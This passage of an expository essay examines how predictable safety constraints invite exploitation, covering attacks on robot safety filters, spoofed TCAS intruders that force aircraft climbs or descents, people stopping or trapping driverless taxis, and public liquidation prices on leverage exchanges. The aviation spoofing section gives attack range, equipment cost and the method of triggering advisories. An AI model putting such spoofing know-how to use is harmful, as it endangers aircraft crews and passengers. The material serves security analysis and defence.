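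The random baseline may be the more worrying result. In these scenarios, about a third of randomly chosen requests made the robot fail at its original task, so a visitor with no bad intentions might cause a failure by accident. We don't know how often a real workplace would be vulnerable. Bao and colleagues chose these scenarios because they were vulnerable, and they say that many others allow no successful attack.

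They then repeated one attack per filter on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, and report that the failures seen in simulation also occurred on the real robot. They limited these trials to the upper body and stationary obstacles because SPARK had not been properly tested on real robots beyond the upper body, moving obstacles are hard to reproduce exactly, and a bad collision could have cost them $50,000. The trials also left out errors in the robot's perception, which might help or hinder an attacker. Manufacturers don't yet include these filters in the default configuration of their humanoids.

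In these states the filter often has no adequate safe command to give, so the study is better evidence about steering a robot than about leaving it only one action. The car at 25 metres still had one command that kept its safety guarantee, and an observer could identify it. When a humanoid's filter finds no solution, no command meets the filter's constraints, and what the robot does next depends on how its makers handle the error. The relaxed filters always produce a command, but they give up part of the guarantee on which the observer's prediction rested. The attacker knows that the task will probably fail, but may not know how the arm will move. He has gained control over the robot's state through an interface open to everyone.

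#### Giving the robot room again

The simplest remedy that Bao and colleagues propose is to stop inserting new requests into tasks the robot has already scheduled. An attacker can't foresee which tasks will come later, so he could no longer make his request at the right moment. The hospital robot would be less flexible, since the glass of water would have to wait. They also suggest filters that adapt their settings to the task and surroundings, and a monitor that halts the robot when it collides. The monitor can't use an ordinary emergency stop, because a humanoid that simply stops may fall over.

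With any of these, the filters still look only one step ahead. A filter that made sure it would still have a safe command later would turn the robot back before it reached a state from which it could not stay safe, but building one for humanoids is an unsolved problem. With 20 grid points per variable, a machine with ten variables would need a grid of about ten trillion points, and a humanoid has dozens of variables. If engineers solve this problem, the robot will have a proper safe set, and an outsider who can compute that set may again be able to predict the robot's next command at its boundary.

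## Aircraft collision avoidance and false intruders

Unlike a robot's safety filter, which sends its commands straight to the motors, an airliner's collision avoidance system usually works through the pilot. It calculates whether the aircraft should climb or descend and announces the instruction aloud in the cockpit, and the pilot has a few seconds to carry it out. International rules require the pilot to obey, so anyone who can predict the instruction can predict the aircraft's next movement. The crews of other aircraft depend on this predictability.

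Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which dates from the 1980s. Since 2005, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has required a collision avoidance system on aircraft that weigh more than 5,700 kg at take-off or are allowed to carry more than 19 passengers.

### How TCAS chooses an instruction

TCAS works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate their altitude, direction and distance. *On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) sets out the tests that TCAS then applies to each of these aircraft, which pilots call intruders. The main test concerns time, because 5 km is ample between aircraft flying side by side but very little between two jets flying head-on.

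At distance R and closing speed v, two aircraft would meet in R/v seconds. TCAS uses a somewhat shorter time,

(R − D²/R) / v,

where D is a fixed distance that grows with altitude. Two aircraft above 20,000 feet that are 2.2 km apart and drifting together at 10 metres per second would take 220 seconds to meet, but a slight turn by either pilot could close the gap much sooner. D is 2.04 km at that altitude, so the formula gives 31 seconds. Within the distance D, the test counts as met unless the aircraft are already separating quickly.

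| Altitude (ft) | Traffic advisory (seconds to closest approach) | Resolution advisory (seconds to closest approach) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | 20 | none |
| 1,000 to 2,350 | 25 | 15 |
| 2,350 to 5,000 | 30 | 20 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 40 | 25 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 45 | 30 |
| Above 20,000 | 48 | 35 |

A traffic advisory warns the crew about an intruder without instructing them to manoeuvre. A resolution advisory instructs them to climb, descend, level off or limit their vertical speed, but never to turn. TCAS issues a resolution advisory only if it also predicts that the aircraft will pass within a vertical limit of 300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude. If two jets at cruising altitude approach head-on at a combined 450 metres per second, the traffic advisory comes when they are 21.9 km apart, and the resolution advisory follows 13 seconds later, at 16.0 km.

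If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two systems coordinate. Each first chooses a direction as it would alone, for example a climb if the intruder is lower, and sends the other a message ruling out a conflicting choice. If the choices still conflict, the system on the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its choice. Aircraft broadcast these numbers, so an outsider can also predict which system will reverse.

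An instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more lets the pilot choose among many climb rates. An adversary may not care which one the pilot picks, since all of them take the aircraft up.

### Why the pilot must obey

In 2002 a DHL cargo aircraft and a Bashkirian Airlines passenger jet were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS instructed the DHL crew to descend and the Bashkirian crew to climb. The Bashkirian crew instead followed an air traffic controller who had told them to descend, so both aircraft descended and collided. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, note that the aircraft would have separated if both crews had followed TCAS, and that the rules had not made clear which instruction took precedence.

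The rules now explicitly require pilots to follow a resolution advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and forbid them from ever manoeuvring in the opposite direction. ICAO expects pilots to respond to the first advisory within five seconds and to later ones within 2.5 seconds. Controllers must let them finish responding. Engineers also changed TCAS so that it can reverse an advisory during an encounter.

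A coordinated advisory assigns each aircraft a maneuver that matches the other's, so it protects them only if both crews follow it, and they have no time to discuss it. The Bashkirian crew's descent might have been reasonable if the DHL aircraft had stayed level or climbed, but they couldn't see which advisory the DHL crew had received. If crews always follow their advisories, neither has to guess what the other will do.

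### What the ACAS X proofs cover

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been developing ACAS X to succeed TCAS. In 2024, Longo and colleagues expected ACAS X to arrive in the 2030s and TCAS to remain in use for decades. TCAS follows a long list of hand-written rules, while ACAS X looks up scores for each possible advisory in a large table. A computer has optimised the table to make collisions unlikely while disturbing pilots as little as possible. The published ACAS X standard includes the tables and working code, so anyone who has it can look up the advisory for a given encounter.

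In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the development team to find out when this advice is safe. They used the official definition of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For each advisory, they defined a safe region of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory can't have a near collision.

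The safe region is based on the flight path of a pilot who complies as weakly as the rules permit. Suppose an aircraft is flying level towards an intruder at the same altitude, and the pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The model allows five seconds for the pilot to react and then assumes an upward acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. If the aircraft stays level until the pilot reacts, it reaches the required climb rate after 8.1 seconds and is 100 feet higher after 10.6 seconds. If the intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally before then, the advisory was issued outside its safe region. A pilot who climbs harder gains more height, so the model needs to check only the weakest permitted response. The model also allows for a pilot who drifts the wrong way before reacting, which makes the region smaller.

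Jeannin and colleagues then proved, using a computer program that checks every step, that no near collision can occur if the encounter starts in a safe region and ACAS X issues only advisories that are safe at that moment. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the theorem and stresses how much depends on the definition of the safe region. The proof covers one intruder at a time and assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed and that ACAS X knows all positions and speeds exactly.

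#### Where the advice leaves the safe regions

The theorem concerns an ideal ACAS X that always stays within the safe regions, so Jeannin and colleagues compared those regions with the real system's advisory table. They checked about 648.6 billion combinations of positions, speeds and earlier advisories, assuming that the pilot reacts after three seconds. In 2.3% of the combinations, the table gave an advisory that failed the safety test although another would have passed. The remaining 97.7% include states in which no advisory passes the test, so not all of them are safe.

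A longer paper by the group, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), reports a similar number of failures, about 15 billion. They make up nearly 8% of the 196 billion states in which ACAS X had not yet issued an advisory. Many of these failures result from a deliberate design choice. ACAS X often begins with mild advice and strengthens it later if necessary, but the original test assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory forever.

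The longer paper therefore adds a fairer test, which an advisory passes if a later one can still correct it. Admissible actions have to meet a similar condition. Failures fell to between 32 and 899 million, or at most 0.14% of all states, depending on the assumed reaction times and accelerations. In another 11 to 14 billion states, about 2%, no advisory passes. Some advisories in those states may still work, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary.

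One failure of the original test shows how an advisory can create a danger. An aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 4,000 feet away horizontally, 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. The horizontal distance shrinks by 200 feet per second, so they pass after 20 seconds. If both keep their vertical speeds, the climbing aircraft will by then be 560 feet above the intruder. But the advisory in the table is not to climb. A pilot who complies at once levels off after gaining 68 feet, while the intruder descends to 100 feet above the aircraft's original altitude. They pass with 32 feet between them unless ACAS X corrects the advice in time. The developers had also found this behaviour in simulations and were addressing it.

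In another case both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher and descending faster, at 3,000 feet per minute. ACAS X advises the pilot to keep descending, but the strongest descent it can request is 2,500 feet per minute, so the aircraft can't avoid the intruder by passing below it. The proofs allow advisories to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or not to descend. The pilot could still choose a climb rate, but only an upward response would avoid the intruder.

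#### An intruder that manoeuvres

Real intruders turn and change speed, sometimes because their own pilots are trying to avoid a collision. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. It proves that, under stated conditions, the pilot always has some manoeuvre that avoids a near collision, whatever the intruder does within its limits. Unlike the straight-line theorem, which covered every way of complying with the advisory, the game theorem guarantees only that a safe response exists, and against an unhelpful intruder that response may have to be extreme.

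Cleaveland and colleagues cap the intruder's vertical acceleration because no strategy can guarantee escape from an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

### Steering an aircraft with a false intruder

All of these proofs assume that the system knows where the intruder is. To trigger an advisory with a real aircraft, an attacker would have to fly it to within seconds of a collision. It is easier to send TCAS the replies of an aircraft that doesn't exist. The advisory depends only on the margin TCAS calculates, which the false replies reduce to almost nothing. The crew therefore hears the same instruction as if a real aircraft were about to collide with them, even when no other aircraft is nearby.

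A better proof wouldn't help against this kind of steering, because a pilot who follows the advisory will stay clear of the recorded intruder. The danger comes from whatever is really at the new altitude, or from the aircraft suddenly changing course while passengers and cabin crew are standing.

The attacker needs to know how the system chooses a manoeuvre, as well as the target's altitude, course and speed. The published standards describe how the system chooses, and aircraft broadcast the rest. The attacker can also choose the direction of the manoeuvre, because a false intruder below the aircraft leads to a climb and one above it to a descent.

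For years researchers suspected that such an attack was possible but couldn't carry it out against real equipment, mainly because TCAS calculates distance from how long a reply takes. Longo and colleagues cite an earlier attempt that was so slow that its false aircraft would have appeared about 900 km away. Their own attack was the first to work, and on a certified aircraft test system they could place false aircraft on the cockpit display and trigger resolution advisories at will. They put the attack's maximum range at 4.2 km and assume a professional attacker with about $10,000 of equipment at a fixed site. An airliner flying straight over the site at 130 metres per second would be in range for about 65 seconds.

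Smith and colleagues estimated in 2020 how often an attack on ACAS X might succeed. They ran its official code in a simulator with 6,000 real flight paths from the area around six airports. The simulated attacker triggered an alert in 44% of runs, and in 79% when the aircraft was flying low. The alerts moved aircraft an average of 590 feet from their original paths, which would use up more than half of a 1,000-foot gap to traffic above or below.

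Creating a false intruder gives an attacker much less control over an aircraft than its pilot has. He can cause a climb or a descent but not a turn, and once the aircraft nears real traffic, its collision avoidance system coordinates with theirs. Smith and colleagues conclude that he can determine only how the disturbance starts. Controllers may then have to redirect several other aircraft around the one responding to the false intruder, and he can't predict how they will do it.

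### Thirty pilots in a simulator

Whether a false advisory moves an aircraft depends on the crew. In *Safety vs. Security*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019) tested this with 30 professional pilots who were qualified on the Airbus A320 or had been before moving to larger Airbus aircraft. Each pilot flew a familiarisation flight and then three flights with different attacks. During the TCAS flight, which lasted about half an hour, the researchers tried to trigger ten alerts with invisible aircraft on collision courses. The pilots knew the study was about cyber attacks but not which ones would occur or when.

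The cockpit control for TCAS has three settings. The normal one gives traffic and resolution advisories, the next gives only traffic advisories, and standby gives neither. By the end of the flight, 26 of the 30 pilots had switched the system to a lower setting.

| Final TCAS setting | Pilots | Continued on route | Made extra avoidance manoeuvres | Returned to departure airport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
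| All advisories | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic advisories only | 15 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Standby | 11 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Pilots who switched the system to traffic advisories alone did so after an average of 4.5 resolution advisories. Those who then switched to standby did so after another 2.8 traffic advisories on average. They cited the extra work and constant distraction. Of the four who left the system at its normal setting, three suspected false alerts but thought lowering the setting was too risky, and the fourth didn't know he could lower it.

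After the flight, 28 of the 30 pilots said the attack had made the aircraft less safe, and all 30 said they would react the same way in a real aircraft. This evidence is weakened by the pilots' expectation of some kind of attack, and a crew without that warning might obey for longer. Each pilot flew a desktop simulator with an Airbus A330 model and generic controls. There was no proper co-pilot, but the experimenter did some of the work of a co-pilot and of air traffic control, without giving advice on decisions.

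An attacker who wants to cause a single climb or descent needs the crew to trust TCAS, and would probably succeed with the first false alert. An attacker could also try to make the crew lose that trust, so that the aircraft flies without its last protection against a collision. This took four or five alerts on average. The transmitter's limited range makes it harder, but the simulation excluded this difficulty by assuming an attacker who covers a large area.

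### The Washington alerts of March 2025

Between 11:10 and 14:10 UTC on 1 March 2025, crews approaching Washington National Airport received TCAS alerts about an aircraft that nobody else could find. In *Unknown Target*, Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the events from public position reports, radio recordings and the reports TCAS broadcasts when it issues an advisory. They counted ten affected aircraft. Eight received resolution advisories, and three crews broke off their landings.

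The intruder always appeared at an altitude of about 700 metres, on average 400 metres from the aircraft that received the alert, ahead and slightly to the left. Visibility was about 5 km, but the pilots didn't see the intruder and air traffic control didn't detect it. A real object would have had to accompany one airliner after another within sight of the pilots. Longo and colleagues therefore consider a transmitter on the ground more plausible.

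To locate the transmitter, they searched for the position that best explained the recorded alerts. In 300,000 simulated cases, their method correctly identified a fixed source 95% of the time, with a typical error of 855 metres. For the Washington alerts, it placed the transmitter about 890 metres from the centre of the prohibited airspace around the US Naval Observatory, where the vice-president lives. They estimated a 94% probability that the transmitter was inside the restricted area. They also built the variant of the attack that best matched the alerts and made a false aircraft appear 1.9 km closer than it should have.

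From this, Longo, Ratto and colleagues conclude that someone probably carried out a cyber attack on aircraft in flight. This contradicts official TCAS advisories, in which authorities treated the weaknesses as confined to laboratories and said no mitigation was available. US authorities had published one in January 2025, weeks before the alerts.

In a letter of 14 April 2025, Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson, the ranking members of the Transportation and Homeland Security committees in the US Congress, instead attributed the interference to counter-drone equipment operated by the Secret Service, which protects the president and vice-president. The FAA had not officially explained the interference by the time of the 2026 paper.

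The estimated location fits the counter-drone explanation at least as well as an attack. The Secret Service has an obvious reason to operate such equipment near the vice-president's home, while a hostile transmitter would have had to operate there for three hours without being stopped. The reconstruction is good evidence that the intruder was false and that its signal came from a fixed place on the ground. It can't establish who sent the signal or whether they meant to affect aircraft, so the data don't support calling the event an attack. A false intruder produces the same instruction whether or not anyone intended it, so the distinction made no difference to the eight crews.

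### What pilot discretion changes

Another part of the pilot study shows that crews are much harder to predict when they may use their own judgement. The researchers triggered false ground-proximity alarms shortly before landing. Crews may disregard this alarm below 1,000 feet if they are certain of their position. On the first approach, 20 of the 30 pilots broke off the landing and 10 landed anyway. Of the 20 who tried again, only one broke off a second time. An attacker who predicted an aborted landing would have been right two times in three on the first approach and one time in 20 on the second.

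The same freedom would make crews less predictable to each other in an encounter between two real aircraft. If each crew independently followed resolution advisories 80% of the time, an attacker who triggered a false advisory would get the manoeuvre he wanted 80% of the time, but both crews in a real encounter would follow their advisories only 64% of the time. The other 36% of encounters wouldn't all end badly, since one aircraft's manoeuvre may be enough if the other holds its course. Doing the opposite of an advisory, as one crew did at Überlingen, is much more dangerous. Some aircraft now fly resolution advisories automatically, which makes their response more reliable in a real encounter but also makes them easier to manipulate with a false advisory.

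Pilots' discretion would help more if they could tell false advisories from real ones, but they have five seconds to react to the first advisory, often in cloud or at night. In the simulator, most pilots needed several alerts before they distrusted the system enough to turn it down, and by then an attacker who wanted only one manoeuvre would have succeeded.

A warning from the ground could reach crews before they hear their first alert. Smith and colleagues suggest using networks of volunteers' radio receivers to detect false aircraft signals. Longo and colleagues calculate that their method would have narrowed the source of the Washington alerts to an area of about four square kilometres within 40 minutes, after two encounters. The alerts continued for three hours, so controllers could have warned the crews who arrived later. But a crew that responds by switching to traffic advisories only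 will also receive no instruction to climb or descend if a real aircraft comes too close.

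## Self-driving cars that always yield to people

An airline crew that suspects a false alert can switch its collision avoidance system to a lower setting. A driverless taxi has nobody on board who can do that, and an adversary can stop it without a transmitter by standing in front of it. Engineers design these cars to avoid hitting people whenever possible, and most people who share the road with them know this.

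### Crossing the road as a game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, they crash. A pedestrian and a car that reach a crossing at the same time are in a similar position, because each would like to go first and neither wants a collision. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, measure both lost time and the harm of a collision in seconds. The table uses invented figures, in which giving way delays either side by 5 seconds and a collision is as bad as losing a million seconds, or about twelve days.

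| | Car drives on | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | pedestrian −5, car 0 | pedestrian −5, car −5 |
| Pedestrian steps out | pedestrian −1,000,000, car −1,000,000 | pedestrian 0, car −5 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Either the pedestrian waits and the car drives on, or the pedestrian steps out and the car stops. The figures don't determine which will happen, so the pedestrian has to consider what the car is likely to do.

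If the car drives on with probability p, a pedestrian who steps out loses 1,000,000p seconds on average, while one who waits loses 5. Stepping out is better only if p is below 1 in 200,000. Pedestrians can rarely be that sure that a human driver will stop. If one driver in 10,000 is drunk or looking at a phone, a pedestrian who steps out loses 100 seconds on average, twenty times as much as one who waits.

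If a car is known never to hit a person, a pedestrian who steps in front of it while it still has room to brake can be sure it will stop. He loses nothing by stepping out, whereas waiting for the car to pass would take him 5 seconds. The car may still have some choice about how hard to brake, but every action the constraint allows brings it to a stop, so the constraint determines the part of the car's behavior that matters to him.

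### Millard-Ball's prediction

Adam Millard-Ball, who studies transport policy, made this argument in his article *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). His earlier summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), notes that on most streets pedestrians give way to cars even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the driver might be inattentive or drunk. Pedestrians know that a self-driving car is neither, and that it will obey the law. UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* reports that he ran his model twice, and that the pedestrian gave way to the human driver but crossed in front of the self-driving car.

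Millard-Ball imagines the result in 2050. Pedestrians cross wherever they like, children play basketball in residential streets, and the centres of Manhattan and San Francisco are gridlocked. Cyclists ride in the middle of the lane because the cars behind them will slow down. Self-driving cars may cut in front of each other, since each can count on the other to brake. In a news release from UC Santa Cruz, he adds that this disadvantage in city traffic could discourage people from adopting the cars. City planners could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or they could give the streets to pedestrians and move drop-off points to the edge of the centre.

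The argument only works if pedestrians can recognise a self-driving car. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that they may not be able to while most cars still have human drivers, so they may keep waiting. This is less of an obstacle in San Francisco, where some activists learned within days to spot driverless cars from 60 feet away, according to Mission Local (2023).

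Pedestrians must also believe that the car will stop. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published a safety analysis covering 270 million miles through June 2026. Waymo estimates that at least 841 people avoided injuries they would otherwise have suffered. A record like this encourages people to ride in the cars, and it also gives anyone who wants to step in front of one reason to believe the risk is small.

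### Whether people take advantage

People readily exploited a self-driving car that yielded to them in an online driving game. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), participants drove towards a one-lane bridge while a self-driving car approached from the other side. The car that started closer had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus one cent for every two seconds the crossing took. In one version, the self-driving car always backed off the bridge if the participant drove onto it.

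Of the 18 people who played this version, 16 forced the car to give way at least once when the car had the right of way. Once players learned that it would reverse, they tended to force it to at every opportunity. Only 32% of the group described their own driving as fair, while 91% said the car's was. But the payments rewarded speed, and the game shows how people respond to the incentive when nobody can get hurt.

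The effect is weaker in real traffic. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used recordings from Waymo's cars to study drivers who changed lanes directly in front of another vehicle. The vehicle behind was a Waymo in 706 cases and had a human driver in 3,172.

| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
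| Gaps below 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps below 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed advantage of the car cutting in | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The difference in median gaps remained when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases where the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. They suggest that some drivers deliberately exploit the Waymo's caution, while others simply feel safe because it brakes reliably. Speed could explain the difference instead, because drivers who cut in front of a Waymo were pulling away faster, and a car that is pulling away can safely enter a shorter gap. Waymos also leave larger gaps to the car ahead, which may change where other drivers choose to cut in. If drivers relied heavily on the Waymo to brake, one would expect more gaps below 5 metres, but there were fewer.

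In Soni and Fox's experiment with a real vehicle, 27 pedestrians each made 20 crossings in front of a small self-driving car. The car was limited to 0.2 metres per second, and the pedestrians took short steps to slow themselves by a similar factor. The pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts. That figure is weak evidence of who had the advantage, because the experimenter moved the car's starting point closer whenever the pedestrian won and farther away whenever they lost. The car's software also didn't always yield.

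The experimenter had to make an emergency stop in front of three participants, who all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the person with the stop switch. They wouldn't have tested so aggressively without that safeguard. Their confidence came from the guarantee that someone would stop the car, whatever the software did.

*Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving* (2025) reports a survey in which pedestrians answered more cautiously about automated vehicles than about manual ones in all but one of the scenarios. The researchers think the exception may reflect a belief that automated vehicles follow traffic rules more strictly. Millard-Ball's argument depends on that belief, but in the other scenarios the belief apparently wasn't strong enough to outweigh a general distrust of the technology.

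Most simulator studies don't test a car that people know will always stop. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) found that in 22 of the studies, or 71%, the car might yield or drive on. When a car announced that it would yield, people became more willing to cross. Simulators may also make people too careful. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites a comparison by Angulo and colleagues (2023), in which pedestrians needed a gap of about 5 seconds at a real crossing in Virginia and 7 seconds in virtual reality.

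The studies suggest that people exploit a car's caution once they have learned that it is reliable and expect no harm, but there is little sign yet that ordinary pedestrians do this often enough to cause the predicted citywide gridlock. A small number of people who want to stop a particular car can cause much more disruption.

### Cones and trapped passengers

In July 2023, members of Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that opposes the dominance of cars, began putting traffic cones on the hoods of driverless taxis run by Waymo and Cruise. According to Mission Local, the cars treated the cones as signs of an emergency, so they stopped. KQED described a taxi that flashed its orange lights and then stayed still. Fortune (2023) quoted the group's complaint that robotaxis block buses and emergency vehicles, and its instruction to put cones only on empty cars.

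The road in front of such a car could be clear. The cone changed only what the car's software inferred about its surroundings, and the software responded with its default for emergencies, so the car was pinned by fallback. To cause this, the activists needed a cone and knowledge of the default.

A person standing near the car has the same effect, and since 2024 people have used this against cars with passengers inside. *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, Griffith's March 2026 report in the New York Times, describes an attack in San Francisco that January. A man punched the windows of a Waymo, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill the three passengers. They called Waymo's support line, whose staff said they wouldn't direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. Riders can't take over the controls. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders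 distracted the man, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave.

In Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes surrounded another Waymo and demanded that the passenger open the door. They gave up after about five minutes. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports a longer attack in San Francisco in May 2026. Two people shattered the windscreen in front of a passenger, who couldn't sound the horn or get customer service to move the car for about ten minutes.

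In all three attacks, the car stayed still because of a rule against moving when a person is close. This rule is stricter than one against hitting people. A car that only had to avoid hitting people could often reverse away from a single attacker in front of it, as a taxi driver could. With five people around the car, the two rules have nearly the same effect, because any movement might hit someone.

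Self-driving cars can block traffic without anyone intending it. Barmann reports that Waymos were stuck in traffic lanes in San Francisco by the end of the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that the cars had struggled with growing numbers of vehicles and pedestrians. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other large events, including World Cup games. Lurie didn't identify the rule responsible in his letter, but a car that waits for everyone nearby will have few chances to move through a crowd. Robotics researchers call this the freezing robot problem. Waymos had also caused gridlock during a power cut in December 2025, that time because they couldn't get through intersections where the traffic lights were out.

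The July blockage most closely resembles Millard-Ball's prediction, although the streets would have been congested even without driverless cars. The pedestrians were leaving a fireworks show and had no reason to test the cars.

### More assertive cars

By late 2025, Waymo had changed how its cars drive. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, says the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He says that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that the change was necessary for Waymo to expand in San Francisco.

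According to electrive's *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025), Waymo's cars hesitate less, pass obstacles more closely and overtake sooner. Observers also saw illegal U-turns and cars that slowed at stop signs without fully stopping. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* reports that Waymo says its software is still meant to follow the rules of the road, but that these rules can conflict. One example is the rule against crossing a double yellow line.

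Other road users have found the new driving style harder to anticipate. The Journal describes a pedestrian crossing in front of a Waymo that began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front. He had expected it to wait longer. The constraint against hitting him still held, but he had been relying on the car's usual wait, which Waymo could change with a software update.

People may still be more cautious around less predictable cars. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), some drivers found the automated cars they met aggressive or hard to read. Seven of 13 participants said the cars' behaviour made them more cautious, and five said it led them to take the initiative. The sample is too small to show which response is more common.

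The update has done very little to make trapping a car harder. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) notes that the cars remain very cautious around crossings when pedestrians are near, and the attacks of January and May 2026 both came after the change. Waymo made its cars less predictable in situations where they already had several options, but a car with a person directly in front of it still has only one option, which is to stop.

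### When having no choice is an advantage

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain in a conflict by visibly giving up some of their options, because the other side then has to adapt. In a well-known illustration, two drivers playing the game of chicken speed toward each other, and one throws his steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it. He can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

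In a game of chicken, a driver who can only go straight is as predictable as a car that must stop for people, because an observer knows for certain what each will do. The driver does much better than the car because his opponent fears the one action he has left, whereas the car's opponent wants it to stop.

The crossing table gives the same result. If the car can't stop, the pedestrian must choose between losing 5 seconds and losing a million, so he waits. This is why people stay off railway tracks when they see a train coming. If the car can't drive on, he loses nothing by stepping out. Either constraint leaves the car only one option, so the pedestrian knows what it will do, but the car saves 5 seconds under the first constraint and loses 5 under the second.

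A commitment also has to be visible before the other side chooses. If both drivers throw away their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash. Pedestrians can commit themselves too, for instance by walking into the road while looking at a phone. An approaching car that is constrained never to hit anyone must then stop, even if it had the right of way.

Soni and Fox propose that the car should sometimes not yield, to restore some of its bargaining power. In their model, the car and the pedestrian repeatedly choose between going fast and going slow as they approach each other. The chance that either slows down on a given turn rises towards one half, but neither is certain to yield before they meet. Because the car might keep going, the pedestrian has a reason to let it pass.

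With the figures in the crossing table, the car would need to drive on in at least one of every 200,000 cases to make a pedestrian hesitate. If people still stepped out a million times a year, the cars would have to hit about five of them. A manufacturer couldn't promise this and also promise that its cars never hit anyone. Soni and Fox suggest that a milder penalty, such as the discomfort of a car coming very close, could replace real collisions. In the best fit to their participants' behaviour, ending up in the same small space as the car was only as bad as losing 3 seconds, but people had little to fear because the car moved slowly and an operator was ready to intervene.

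Cooper and colleagues found a way to deter people without endangering them. In a second version of the bridge game, if a participant forced the car back, the car drove onto the bridge first in the next round and blocked it for about 18 seconds. This left the participant at most 2 cents of the usual 13. Of the 37 participants, 31 took advantage of the car at least once, but most of those stopped after a few rounds. Blocking the bridge was one of the car's admissible actions, so it never had to threaten a collision.

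This works only if the car meets the same person again and recognises him. A pedestrian in a large city may never see the same taxi twice, so the police would usually have to impose any penalty. Barmann mentions that prosecutors charged a man with felony vandalism in 2025 over four incidents involving Waymos. But after the attack in May 2026, the police recorded only "malicious mischief", and Waymo refused to give the passenger its video.

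Waymo could also relax the rule against moving near people without giving up its promise not to hit them. If a car's cameras showed clear road behind it, support staff could let it reverse slowly away from an attacker in front. That might have shortened the attack in January 2026. It would have helped the passenger in Los Angeles less, because attackers surrounded the car.

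## Leveraged traders whose liquidation prices are public

When a trader bets with borrowed money, the exchange will close his position without his consent if the price moves far enough against him. On some exchanges anyone can look up the price at which this will happen, so a rival with enough money may try to push the market to that price.

### How a forced sale works

A trader with a leverage of 20 puts up 5 dollars of his own for every 100 dollars of an asset and borrows the rest. Traders call this money margin, and this section uses the word in that sense rather than to mean distance from a limit. To protect the lender, the exchange requires him to keep a minimum share of the position's value, called the maintenance margin. If his share falls below that minimum, the exchange sells the asset, which is called a liquidation.

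Suppose he buys one unit at price P₀ with leverage L. He borrows P₀(1 − 1/L). At a later price P, his equity, the amount he would keep after repaying the loan, is P − P₀(1 − 1/L). If the maintenance margin is m, liquidation begins when his equity has fallen to mP:

P − P₀(1 − 1/L) = mP,

which gives

P = P₀(1 − 1/L) / (1 − m).

With an entry price of 100, a leverage of 20 and a maintenance margin of 2.5%, the liquidation price of a long position is 95/0.975, or about 97.44. At lower leverage, the liquidation price is much further below the entry price.

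| Leverage | Trader's own money | Liquidation price | Fall needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 51.28 | 48.7% |
| 5 | 20 | 82.05 | 17.9% |
| 10 | 10 | 92.31 | 7.7% |
| 20 | 5 | 97.44 | 2.6% |

While the market price is above the liquidation price, the trader can hold, buy, sell or add money. Once it falls below, the exchange's default replaces his choice with a forced sale. An observer then knows that a sale is coming and roughly how large it will be.

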